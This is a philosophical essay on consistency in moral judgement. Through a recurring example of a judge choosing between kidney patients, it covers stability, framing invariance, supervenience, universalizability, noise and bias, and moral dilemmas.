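# Consistency in Moral Judgement, and How to Infer a Reasoner's Implicit Rules

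## What does consistency mean for moral judgements?

Consistency in moral judgement is agreement among the answers that a person, a court or a computer program gives to moral questions. Moral philosophers study it because they test general theories against judgements about particular cases, and psychologists because they infer a person's values from such judgements. It takes several forms, and a reasoner can have one without the others.

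Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need a transplant. The surgeon gives both files to a judge (anyone who passes judgement, in or out of court) and asks her to choose. On Monday she picks patient A. The operation is delayed, the surgeon asks again on Thursday, and the judge picks patient B. Neither patient's condition has changed, and she has neither heard nor thought of a new argument. Experimenters have repeatedly given volunteers hypothetical kidney choices in much this way.

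The judge lacks stability, which means giving the same answer when asked the same question again if nothing relevant has changed. If A had caught an infection on Wednesday that ruled out surgery, switching from A to B would have been a response to new information, and she would still count as stable.

Framing invariance means making the same judgement when only the wording or order of the questions changes. The judge lacks it if she names A both when the surgeon asks who should get the kidney and when he asks who should go without.

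Like-case consistency means giving the same verdict on different cases that are alike in every morally relevant respect. A judge lacks it if she gives a kidney to patient A over patient B but later gives one to patient D over patient C, even though C matches A and D matches B in everything that bears on the choice.

A reasoner has principle coherence when her verdicts on cases agree with the general principles she endorses. The judge lacks it if she holds that whoever has waited longest should come first but then chooses B over A, who has waited two years longer.

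These distinctions are not perfectly sharp. If an experimenter repeats a made-up case and changes only the patients' names, one could call the result either the old case in new words or a new case just like the old one, and the choice matters little. In practice, if a judge's answers vary even when the wording stays the same, one answer to each of two wordings cannot show whether the wording made the difference. An observer has to put each wording to her several times, or compare large groups of people.

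### Steady contradictions and wavering without contradiction

A person can contradict herself without changing her mind. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025), Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who uses the methods of experimental psychology, illustrates this with sets of three intuitions, which are claims that seem true before any argument for them. A person can steadily hold all three intuitions in a set even though they cannot all be true.

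One of Knobe's sets of intuitions makes up the philosophical problem of moral luck. Two drivers are careless in exactly the same way, but one gets home without incident while the other kills a pedestrian. The first driver seems to deserve little blame and the second a great deal, yet it also seems that a difference in outcome alone cannot change how much blame a person deserves. Knobe reports that he has all three intuitions whenever he considers such cases. His judgements are perfectly stable, but his two verdicts conflict with a principle he also finds compelling. Under that principle the two cases are alike in every relevant respect, so he also fails at like-case consistency.

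Knobe treats framing in the same way. In a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the choice is between a cautious option and a gamble. Under one description, the cautious option saves 200 people, while the gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Under the other, the cautious option lets 400 people die, while the gamble has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The options are the same, since saving 200 out of 600 leaves 400 dead. Knobe finds that the cautious option seems right under the first description and the gamble seems right under the second, but also that the right answer cannot differ between them. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer knows it is an illusion. If he is right,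 a failure of framing invariance can be as stable as anything in a person's moral outlook.

The judge with the kidney may be the opposite case. On Monday she believes that A should have it, but by Thursday she has dropped that belief and believes that B should. Her beliefs at any one time don't contradict each other. Her principles need not reveal a contradiction either, if they don't decide between two patients as closely matched as A and B. Her Monday and Thursday judgements conflict in the way that two colleagues' judgements might.

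Other combinations are possible. A judge could choose A over B and D over C every time she was asked, so that her judgements were stable but still treated like cases differently. Or she could treat like cases alike by always choosing the younger patient (if youth is a relevant consideration), while insisting that waiting time should decide.

### Likeness between cases

Like-case consistency, the demand to treat like cases alike, depends on which differences between cases are morally relevant. Philosophers have two general theses in this area, and both are easy to confuse with that demand.

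Supervenience is the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral respect. On this view, if one act is wrong and another is right, there must also be a non-moral difference between them.

*Supervenience in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second act matched his in how much was stolen and how, the trust customers placed in the manager, what he did with the money and everything that followed, it seems impossible that the second act could be right.

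Put like this, the thesis concerns acts and their properties, not anyone's opinions. The philosopher James Klagge stated a counterpart for judgements, that a person makes a mistake by treating two circumstances as morally different while believing them identical in all the underlying respects. Someone can accept Klagge's version without taking a view on whether moral properties exist. It also leaves open what kind of mistake this is, which might be a false belief, an unjustified one, a misuse of moral words or a moral fault in its own right.

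Supervenience is a weak requirement, because any two real patients differ in some non-moral respect and the thesis does not specify which differences are morally relevant. A judge who turns C down because his bed is by the window has pointed to a non-moral difference, so she has not violated supervenience. She has still violated like-case consistency, unless being by the window is morally relevant.

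Universalizability is the thesis that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case is committed to the same judgement about every case with the same relevant features. It concerns the commitments of the person judging, whereas supervenience in its plain form concerns the things judged.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare made universalizability one of the two pillars of his ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example of a man who has lent money to one person and borrowed from another, in a country where creditors may send their debtors to prison. If the man says only "I will put my debtor in prison", there may be nothing further to say to him. If he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle such as "creditors should imprison debtors when nothing else will recover the debt". By that principle, his own creditor should imprison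 him if nothing else will recover what he owes. He cannot object that this time he is the one who would go to prison, because Hare's thesis does not count a mere difference of identity as relevant.

A universal principle in Hare's sense can be narrow. "Always give true evidence on oath" is much narrower than "Always tell the truth", but both are fully universal because neither refers to a particular individual. A judge can therefore satisfy universalizability with a long rule for allocating kidneys, full of exceptions for infections and earlier transplants. "Give it to Anna" is shorter but not universal, because it refers to a particular person.

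### Being right and being repeatable

In everyday speech, a reliable judge is one who tends to be right. Psychologists also call a test or rater reliable when repetition gives the same result, which is a different property. Using "reliability" for the tendency to be right and "stability" for repeatability avoids much confusion.

A judge can be consistent without being right. Suppose she always gives the kidney to the patient who will benefit less from it, when in each of her cases the patient who will benefit more ought to have it. She gives the same answer when a case is repeated or reworded, and she treats like cases alike. Her verdicts also agree with her principles, because she endorses the principle that kidneys should go where they do least good. She is therefore consistent in all four ways, although every verdict is wrong. Santa Clara University's *Consistency and Ethics* makes the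 general point that people may be perfectly consistent in their principles and values even though the principles are incorrect and the values misplaced.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error in judgement, noise and bias. Noise is unwanted variation among answers to the same question. It can occur between judges, as when two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, or within a single judge who answers differently on different days.

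Bias is error that stays the same each time. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman described it as the average error in a set of judgements.

The word "unwanted" belongs in the definition of noise because variety among answers is sometimes harmless or even welcome. Olivier Sibony, who wrote a book on noise with Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, insisted on this point in the same interview.

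Suppose the judge scores the strength of a patient's claim from 0 to 100 on three separate days, and the correct score is 60.

| Scores on three days | Bias (average error) | Noise (standard deviation) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 50, 60, 70 | 0 | about 8.2 | about 67 |
| 60, 70, 80 | 10 | about 8.2 | about 167 |

In every row, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, so each adds to the total whatever the size of the other. The noise is the same in the last two rows, although only one set of scores centres on the truth. An observer can therefore measure a judge's noise without knowing the right answer, but he needs to know it to measure her bias.

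In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman points out that people can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman, but can't find noise that way. Noise is a statistical property of many decisions, so the choice of A on Monday was not noisy when taken alone.

The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who, with only the print to go on, calls it a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. This analyst is noisy. If the analyst changes the answer after hearing that the ballistics evidence suggests a different conclusion, the article calls the change bias. This is a looser use of the word than Kahneman's average error, because outside information produces a steady error only if it keeps pushing the analyst the same way.

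### Rules that fit and rules that produce

Suppose an observer reviews forty of the judge's past decisions and finds that she chose the younger patient every time. He says he has discovered her rule. She has never mentioned this rule and may be surprised to hear of it.

An implicit rule is one that fits a reasoner's answers, or produces them, whether or not the reasoner can state it. These are different claims. A rule fits the answers if it describes them correctly, and it produces them if it is part of what causes the reasoner to give them.

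The American philosopher W. V. Quine drew a closely related distinction for grammar, between rules that fit speech and rules that guide it. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he imagines two systems of English grammar, an old-fashioned one that draws on the Latin grammarians and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposes that they are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they mark out exactly the same infinite set of sentences as well formed. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English by the old system, boys at another learn it by the new one, and all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned by it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, whom neither system guides.

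In Quine's sense, behaviour fits a rule whenever it conforms to it, as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps cause it, and Quine reserved the word for people who know the rule and can state it. He was wary of an intermediate case he found in the linguist Noam Chomsky, in which a speaker heeds a rule without being able to state it, and he asked what evidence could show that one unspoken rule was at work rather than an equivalent one. A rule that produces moral verdicts may well be of this intermediate kind, so "producing" is wider than Quine's "guiding". It is disputed whether anyone can tell a rule that produces verdicts from one that merely fits them.

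The forty kidney decisions show how the two claims differ. If the younger patient also had more years of life to gain in all forty pairs, then "choose the younger" and "choose the one with more years to gain" fit the decisions equally well. One of these rules may have produced the decisions, or the judge may have followed neither and gone by how frail each patient looked. The principle she professes may be different again, since she may sincerely say that she goes by waiting time.

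Nothing about the patients changed between Monday and Thursday, so no rule that chooses between them using only facts about them can fit both of her answers. A rule that prescribes A on Mondays and B on Thursdays fits both, but it is very unlikely to have produced either.

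## Must a reliable moral judge answer the same question the same way?

The kidney judge chose A on Monday and B on Thursday, though nothing relevant had changed. Someone who thinks a reliable judge cannot do this might argue from truth, from the way moral facts depend on other facts, from rationality, or from the needs of the people affected by her verdicts. The argument from truth is the strongest, but even that argument is compatible with a very reliable judge occasionally reversing herself.

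### Two answers and one truth

1. The judge gives incompatible answers to the same question on two occasions.
2. Nothing relevant changes in between, so whatever answer is correct on the first occasion is also correct on the second.
3. Incompatible answers to one question cannot both be correct.
4. Therefore at least one of her answers is wrong.

Premise 3 is close to a definition, since "incompatible" answers are answers that cannot both be correct. Premise 1 is easier to doubt. If the two patients are equally good choices, a judge who picks A one day and B another has not contradicted herself, though ties and moral dilemmas need separate discussion.

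A reversal therefore proves that at least one of the two answers was wrong. Suppose the surgeon asks the judge about 100 pairs of patients, then asks about the same pairs a week later, and she reverses herself on 20 of them. At least 20 of her 200 answers must be wrong, an error rate of at least 10 per cent. The surgeon can work this out without knowing which patient in any pair deserved the kidney.

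The general version needs two quantities. Let *e* be the chance that the judge errs on any one occasion, and *d* the chance that her two answers to a question conflict. A conflict requires an error on the first occasion or on the second, and the chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So

*d* ≤ *e* + *e* = 2*e*, and therefore *e* ≥ *d*/2.

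If she errs more on one occasion than on the other, the same reasoning shows that her average error is at least *d*/2. The proof does not assume that her errors are independent, so the bound holds even if she is tired in both weeks, or remembers her first answer and repeats it.

| Error rate on each occasion | Highest possible conflict rate | Conflict rate if errors are random |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2% |
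| 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

If every question has two possible answers and the same independent chance of error, *e*, the conflict rate in the last column is 2*e*(1 − *e*).

A judge who is right 99 times in 100 must therefore repeat her answer at least 98 per cent of the time. Only a perfectly reliable judge must always repeat her answer, and the required consistency falls quickly as reliability falls. A judge who is right three times in four, which may be respectable on hard questions, could reverse herself on half of them.

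A low conflict rate does not show that the error rate is low. The judge who always sends the kidney where it will do least good has a conflict rate of zero and an error rate of 100 per cent. When there are only two possible answers, a conflict means that exactly one answer was wrong, and agreement means that both were right or both were wrong. If *s* is the share of questions that the judge gets wrong both times, then *e* = *d*/2 + *s*. In the surgeon's test, the 80 pairs on which she agreed with herself might all be right, which makes her error rate 10 per cent, or all be wrong, which makes it 90 per cent. Asking the questions again measures *d* but not *s*.

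The proof also holds when the two questions are worded differently. If "who should get the kidney?" and "who should go without?" have the same correct solution, then conflicts between her answers set the same minimum for her errors. Framing invariance therefore matters to a reliable judge for the same reason stability does.

### Unchanged facts and a changed verdict

Another argument takes supervenience as its second premise.

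1. Every non-moral fact about the choice is the same on Thursday as it was on Monday.
2. Cases that are the same in every non-moral respect are the same morally.
3. So if A ought to have had the kidney on Monday, A ought to have it on Thursday.
4. So the judge has no ground for changing her verdict.

Premise 1 is strictly false, because the date is a non-moral fact and it differs between Monday and Thursday. Supervenience alone is compatible with a morality in which A deserves the kidney on Mondays and B deserves it on Thursdays. To reach step 3, we have to add a moral assumption that supervenience does not supply, namely that the date makes no moral difference. Hardly anyone would reject this assumption, just as hardly anyone thinks that the wrongness of a killing depends on whether it happened in Greenland or in England.

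Given this, step 3 follows, which is about what ought to happen to the patients. It supports the assumption in the argument from truth that the correct answer stays the same from one occasion to the next. Step 4, which is about the judge, does not follow. If Monday's verdict was mistaken, she has a very good reason to change it. But she cannot justifiably believe that she was right both times.

Hare's universalizability applies more directly to the judge. When she says on Monday that A ought to have the kidney, she commits herself to the same verdict on Thursday's case, which has the same relevant features. She can't stand by both verdicts if she says on Thursday that B ought to have it, but she can take back the first and say it was wrong. She could even switch every week, as long as she disowned the previous week's verdict each time, so a judge can satisfy universalizability and still be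 useless.

Two much older versions of the idea differ on this point. The English philosopher Samuel Clarke, in lectures published in 1705, held that whatever I judge reasonable for another person to do for me, I declare "by the same judgment" reasonable for me to do for him in a like case. Clarke's rule concerns what a single judgement implies. Richard Cumberland, a philosopher and bishop of the previous generation, wrote that whoever judges truly must judge alike in like cases, even if one of the cases happens at another time or belongs to another man. Cumberland's rule covers judgements made on different days, but only because he restricted it to people who judge truly, and true judgements agree whenever anyone makes them.

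So supervenience constrains the moral facts, and universalizability constrains a judge's commitments at any one time. Neither prevents her from later changing her answer to the same question unless we also assume that her answers are correct, which is the argument from truth again.

### Coherence as a requirement of reason

Perhaps wavering is a fault even in a judge who has no access to the truth, because it is irrational. In an abstract for the University of St Andrews' *Epistemology Seminar* (2019), the philosopher Alex Worsnip gave a short argument that people ought to be coherent. With a further premise to cover the kidney judge, it runs:

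1. Some combinations of attitudes are irrational because the attitudes do not cohere.
2. A person ought not to be irrational.
3. So a person ought not to have those combinations of attitudes.
4. A judge who says A on Monday and B on Thursday has such a combination.
5. So she ought not to do it.

Two examples make the first premise attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Something has gone wrong in his thinking, whichever belief is false. It also describes Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would disagree about which belief Ravi should give up, but they can agree that the two conflict. Philosophers call this kind of coherence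 structural rationality, to distinguish it from responding well to one's reasons and evidence, and an observer can check for it without first settling any moral question.

Inconsistency is not always irrational. The same article discusses the preface paradox, in which an author believes each claim in her book but writes in the preface that at least one of them must be false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but she seems reasonable. A moral judge is in the same position if she stands by each of her verdicts but accepts that, given her record, some of them are surely wrong.

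Premise 4 is the weak point of the argument as applied to the kidney judge, because she never holds both beliefs at once. To show that she is irrational, one needs a rational requirement that links attitudes at different times. Some philosophers accept one, a ban on abandoning beliefs or intentions arbitrarily. Others, including Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, deny that any requirement links beliefs held at different times. On their view, her rationality on Thursday depends only on whether her beliefs that day fit together and fit the evidence she has then. The ban is also hard to formulate. A rule that she must keep Monday's verdict would bind her to a careless verdict as firmly as to a careful one. But if she could drop the verdict whenever her reasons no longer supported it, those reasons would mostly determine what she should believe, and the ban would add little.

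Premise 2 has drawn more criticism. In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Niko Kolodny doubted that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. Daoust (2023), in *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles*, sorts Kolodny's case into three objections.

The first is that coherence would create reasons out of nothing. Ava, a character in the encyclopedia article, has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. If she has a reason to intend whatever she believes she ought to do, she seems to have a reason to intend this, merely because she has adopted a mad belief. Many philosophers answer that the requirement applies to the combination of belief and intention. Ava must either form the intention or drop the belief, and she would do much better to drop the belief.

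Kolodny's second objection is that coherent people can be completely wrong, so it is hard to see how coherence helps. According to Daoust (2020), Kolodny thinks true belief is what matters when we form beliefs.

The third objection is that coherence gives the person deciding no further reason for her conclusion. Suppose the judge's evidence shows conclusively that A will benefit more, and she concludes that A will. She could add that it would be incoherent to accept the evidence and not the conclusion, but the evidence has already settled the question. Worsnip, who defends coherence, accepts that counting both the evidence and coherence would be a kind of double-counting. By the same reasoning, the judge's Monday verdict is not a further fact about A's claim to the kidney. On Thursday she can treat it as evidence, much as she would a colleague's opinion, but only to the extent that it was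 likely to be right.

John Broome, a philosopher at Oxford, has defended coherence while conceding much of this. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, he called it an open question whether people necessarily have reason to satisfy the requirements of rationality. In *Is rationality normative?* (2007), he looked for a satisfactory argument that they do and found none. He nevertheless affirmed in a 2013 book that they do. According to the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, Broome held there that if rationality requires something of a person, that fact is a reason for her to do it, although he had spent a chapter rejecting arguments for this claim. His position will not persuade anyone who shares Kolodny's doubt.

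A better reply uses Broome's (2021) distinction, in *Rationality versus normativity*, between being rational and doing what one has reason to do. On his account, rationality is a property of a person's mind. Someone who intends to drink a glass of liquid is equally rational whether it is gin or petrol, as long as nothing in her mind registers the difference, even though she has a strong reason not to drink petrol. If he is right, an incoherent judge is irrational whether or not she has a reason to be coherent, so Kolodny's doubt does not undermine premise 1. But calling her irrational may then be a weaker criticism. The chapter *Reasons and Rationality* also points out that if we have no reason to be consistent in our beliefs, we might doubt that consistency is a rational requirement at all.

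Worsnip answers the third objection by treating coherence as a limit on a person's options, not as a reason for choosing among them. As Daoust explains Worsnip's view, a person who deliberates first works out which options are open to her, then weighs the reasons for and against each, and then chooses. Coherence rules out some options at the first step, such as "Go to the park and don't go to the park". It also rules out the kidney judge's option of saying "A was the right choice on Monday and B is the right choice now, with nothing changed". She may stand by A or retract it, and coherence does not favour either.

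This reply is convincing about beliefs that a person holds together, and it fits Worsnip's account of incoherence in *What is (In)coherence?* (2017). On that account, attitudes are incoherent when part of what it is to have them is being disposed to give up at least one on seeing clearly that one has them all. The kidney judge could test herself this way by reading her Monday answer on Thursday. If she really believes both verdicts, and believes that nothing has changed, she should feel some pressure to drop one. Clashing intuitions, however, can persist under this scrutiny, as Knobe's do about the two careless drivers. He would be incoherent in Worsnip's sense only if he went on to *believe* all three.

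*Explaining the Virtue of Consistency* (2021) similarly treats consistency as a disposition to correct oneself so that one's beliefs, preferences and actions tend to be consistent. A judge can have that disposition and still give different answers on different days if nobody shows her the conflict. But if she sees the conflict and refuses to repair it, we can fairly call that refusal irrational.

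### Living with an unstable judge

The practical argument starts from other people.

1. People who depend on a judge need to predict her verdicts, to hold her to account for them, and to know that nobody can fix the verdict by choosing how to put the question.
2. An unstable judge frustrates all three needs.
3. So a judge on whom others depend ought to be stable.

Prediction is the simplest case. A patient who knows that the judge always favours whoever has waited longest can estimate his chances and plan his life around them, even if he thinks the rule a bad one. If her answer depends on the day, he cannot. Accountability suffers for a related reason. A critic who wants to challenge a verdict has to find what the judge relied on and argue that it was mistaken or irrelevant. If the next hearing of the same case could go the other way for no reason, there may be nothing in particular to challenge.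 (Fairness between one patient and another is a separate complaint.)

The third need requires more care, because different kinds of inconsistency let people steer a judge in different ways. Random inconsistency helps anyone who can ask repeatedly. Suppose the judge favours A over B 70 per cent of the time, with each answer independent of the others, and a relative of B may ask again until he gets the answer he wants. His chance of getting it is 30 per cent if he asks once, and 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, if he can ask up to five times.

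A judge can answer consistently each time a question is worded the same way and still be swayed by a change in wording. In the problem where a disease threatens 600 people, suppose someone consistently prefers the cautious option when it is described as saving 200 people, but prefers the gamble when the cautious option is described as one in which 400 die. Whoever writes the description can then determine which option that person chooses.

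Circular preferences have a similar effect. Suppose the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The surgeon has one kidney and compares two patients, then compares the winner with the third. If he starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. Whichever pair he starts with, the patient he holds back until last gets the kidney. Premise 2 is therefore true of an unstable judge, but stability alone would not meet the third need. The judge also has to answer the same way under different wordings and rank the patients without a cycle.

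Decision theorists call the circular case a money pump. Someone with these preferences who owns B will pay a little to swap it for A, a little more to swap A for C, and a little more again to swap C for B. She then has B again, but less money. Some philosophers have suggested that incoherent attitudes are irrational because they expose people to this kind of loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard objection that the loss is purely hypothetical and only someone with full knowledge of her mind could inflict it, so it may be a symptom of irrationality rather than the explanation. That objection seems right about rationality in general, but it matters less for a judge in a public role, because someone always chooses the wording and order of her questions. That person may care who wins, and could exploit her inconsistency knowing only how she tends to answer.

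The practical argument for stability is strong for a court or a transplant committee, but weak for someone thinking over an old quarrel in private. It has no bearing on whether the judge is right, since a consistently cruel judge is also easy to predict and hard to steer.

### Consistency without moral truth

The practical argument also works without moral truths, because it depends only on people having plans and interests. How well each of the other arguments works depends on what one substitutes for truth.

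According to error theory, moral claims are meant to describe moral facts, but there are none. Every claim that someone ought to have the kidney is then false. The inequality *e* ≥ *d*/2 still holds, but it is no use for estimating the judge's error rate, which is 100 per cent however consistently she answers.

Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes, such as approval or intention, and do not describe facts. They can still object to contradictory judgements, because attitudes can clash even though they are neither true nor false. The encyclopedia article lists intending to do something while intending not to do it among the plausible cases of structural irrationality, and the judge who intends to give the only kidney to A and also to B has intentions that conflict in this way. The attitude has to be more like an intention than a liking, because a person can like both pasta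 and pizza without conflict. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard accordingly treats judgements about what one ought to do as something close to plans.

Hare thought that moral judgements are prescriptions, closer to commands than to reports, and that their universalizability comes from the logic of the word "ought". A creditor who says that he ought to imprison his debtor is therefore committed to saying that his own creditor ought to imprison him in the same circumstances, whether or not there are moral facts.

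Some expressivists, known as quasi-realists, go further and claim the right to speak of truth. They hold that saying "it is true that A should have the kidney" does little more than repeat that A should have it. They can therefore sincerely say that the judge's two answers cannot both be correct. They can then use the whole argument from truth, including the *d*/2 bound, although what they count as an error will reflect their own moral outlook. Expressivists who reject talk of truth still rule out holding clashing attitudes at the same time. Their best objection to a change from Monday to Thursday is the practical one that plans are of little use, to the planner or to anyone else, if they change for no reason.

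Relativists believe in moral truth, but hold that a judgement is true only relative to some standard. If the standard is the moral code of the judge's society, it is the same on Thursday as on Monday. So if the code settles the choice at all, her two answers cannot both be true by it, and the bound applies to how often she misapplies it. If the standard is instead her own outlook at the moment of speaking, and that outlook has really changed, each answer may be true by the standard of its day, and the argument from truth fails. It fails completely on the simplest form of this view, where "A should have the kidney" means only "I now favour A", because a sincere judge would then be right every time, however often she changed her answer.

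People seem to expect more consistency in moral judgements than in matters of taste. A diner can order pasta one day and pizza the next without criticism, but someone who called capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next could expect to be asked why. Tamar Kreps and Benoît Monin (2014) found that people regard decisions as more committal and less flexible when they supposedly rest on moral rather than other concerns. Kreps and colleagues (2017) later found that people saw leaders as hypocritical, ineffective and unworthy of support if those leaders took a moral stance and then changed their minds.

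These results are evidence against the menu view as an account of what people think they are doing when they judge. They are less direct evidence about *arbitrary* change, because non-moral concerns include much besides taste, and a leader may change position for good reasons, yet the public punishes those changes along with the unjustified ones. If people also penalise reasoned changes of moral view, they demand more stability than any of the four arguments can justify.

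## When may a good judge give different answers?

The argument from truth applies to the kidney judge only if her two answers are incompatible and nothing relevant changed between them. Most excuses for varying answers are that one of these conditions is not met. Others are that the answers are inconsistent but the inconsistency is not a serious fault. Some excuses apply even when a judge is asked the identical question twice, while others apply only to different questions that look alike.

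### Moral dilemmas

Suppose the hospital has promised the next kidney to A and, through a clerk's mistake, to B as well. Perhaps each ought to have it, although only one can. Philosophers call a situation a genuine moral dilemma if someone ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither obligation overrides the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* takes an example from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children he will kill, and threatens to kill both if she refuses.

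The promises matter because a shortage alone need not create a dilemma. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) holds that having to choose among equally needy people is not in itself a dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on the chooser's help.

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), the English philosopher Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Someone who discovers that two of his beliefs cannot both be true has reason to doubt at least one, but someone who wants two incompatible things can get one and still want the other. Williams thought that moral conflicts often resemble conflicts of desire, because an obligation that is overridden may still have applied, and he took regret as a sign of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes an imaginary ship's officer who beats drowning people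 away from a dangerously full lifeboat. He has saved as many as he could, but it would be wrong to tell him not to give what he did a second thought.

Some philosophers reply that genuine dilemmas are logically impossible. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) illustrates the problem with the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at a distant gym, both at 7pm.

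1. Mary ought to go to the airport at seven.
2. Mary ought to go to the gym at seven.
3. She cannot do both.
4. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
5. If she ought to do something, she can do it.

It follows from 1, 2 and 4 that Mary ought to do both, and from 3 and 5 that it is not the case that she ought to do both. Williams avoided the contradiction by rejecting 4, the agglomeration principle. He said that someone in Mary's position thinks she ought to do each of the two things, but does not think she ought to do both.

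Beirlaen objects that we need agglomeration elsewhere. Suppose that Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and that as a pacifist he ought not to fight. We have to combine these two obligations to conclude that he ought to perform alternative service. Beirlaen would therefore combine obligations only when a person can fulfil them together, which gives the right result for both Mary and Smith.

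This repair does not answer another argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers stronger. Suppose that whoever ought to do something also ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. If Mary ought to go to the gym and ought to go to the airport, and going to the gym involves staying away from the airport, then she ought both to go to the airport and to stay away from it. Hardly anyone accepts that one act can be both obligatory and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reply that an obligation to do something does not always extend to what it necessarily involves.

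Even if dilemmas are real, the principles that lead to them may be consistent. In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus counted a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises. Mary's only principle is that one should keep one's promises. She cannot obey it tonight, but there is a possible world in which nobody ever makes two promises that clash, and everyone there could obey it. By Marcus's definition, then, the principle is consistent. By contrast, a man who thinks that he ought to avoid all blood sports and also that he ought to go foxhunting has inconsistent principles, because he couldn't obey both in any possible world. (The example is Williams's, who doubted that such cases were interesting.)

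The more usual advice is to revise standards that conflict. Santa Clara University gives the example of an employee who believes that he must obey his employer and must not harm innocent people. His employer then assigns him a project that might harm them. On this view, he has to change at least one standard to be consistent. Marcus's definition lets him keep both, since he could follow both in a possible world where employers never give such orders.

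Her test is easy to pass. "The younger patient must have the kidney" and "the patient who has waited longer must have it" pass it together, because there is a possible world in which the younger patient has always waited longer. This doesn't help a judge whose younger patient has waited less. According to Greenspan (1983), Marcus held that a moral code can still guide action if it includes a second-order principle of avoiding situations where its rules conflict. That principle could have helped the hospital before it made its second promise, but it doesn't help a judge who already faces the conflict.

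Opponents of dilemmas say that the judge's only obligation is to give the kidney to A or to B, so she does nothing wrong whichever she chooses. Her regret does not refute this view, because people can regret an act without thinking it wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain, but she need not think that she did wrong. If the judge's feeling is guilt, which includes the belief that one has done wrong, then calling it appropriate assumes what the argument set out to prove. The encyclopedia credits this objection to McConnell, whose *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) was an early criticism of dilemmas. Fives (2024) also argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why one should feel regret for not acting on a defeated reason. The objection shows that regret does not prove that dilemmas exist, though there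 may still be dilemmas.

If the double promise does create a dilemma, the judge can give different true answers to the same question on different days. Asked who ought to have the kidney, she can say A on Monday and B on Thursday, but each answer is incomplete. If the surgeon asks about the patients separately, the judge should say every time that each ought to have it. It would be a mistake to deny on Monday that B ought to have it. *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas* goes further and suggests that in a dilemma a contradiction is true as well as false. That might excuse even the denial, but only by giving up the assumption that incompatible answers cannot both be correct.

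### Ties, parity and vagueness

Without the promises, A and B may be equally good choices. If two people are drowning and a rescuer can save only one, few would say she does wrong by saving either. A judge who picks A on Monday and B on Thursday likewise makes no mistake if their claims to the kidney are equal. But she is mistaken if she says on either day that the person she picked *must* have it.

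The surgeon therefore has to know what the judge meant by her answers. She reversed herself on 20 of the 100 pairs, which seemed to prove at least 20 errors in her 200 answers. If 15 of those pairs were ties and she was only picking, the other five reversals prove at least five errors, or 2.5 per cent. The surgeon could find out by allowing a third answer, "either may have it". A good judge should give that answer every time she sees a tied pair, so a tie excuses different answers to the same question only if the question forces her to pick.

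Exact ties are probably rare, but there are many pairs in which neither patient seems to have the stronger claim. Suppose A has waited one year and would gain twelve years of life, B has waited five years and would gain eight, and the judge can't say whose claim is stronger. If the claims were exactly equal, one more month of life for A should tip the choice to A. But she may find the choice just as hard with the extra month, which suggests that the claims were not equal. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument.

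Ruth Chang (2017) argues that choices may be hard because the options are on a par, which means that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. According to *Parity and Comparability*, she argues that some options are neither better than, worse than nor equally as good as each other, that they are nevertheless comparable, and that the difficulty is not due to vagueness.

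The argument that A and B are comparable proceeds by small steps. A patient who would gain eight years, like B, but has waited only one day would clearly have a weaker claim than A, so those two are comparable. If his wait grew one day at a time, his claim would match B's when the wait reached five years. If one extra day can never make comparable claims incomparable, then A and B are comparable too.

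Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this reasoning depends on the vagueness of "comparable". It resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, although removing enough grains obviously does. The objection is serious because the judge may have no better grounds for confidence that one more day cannot matter than for the same confidence about one grain of sand.

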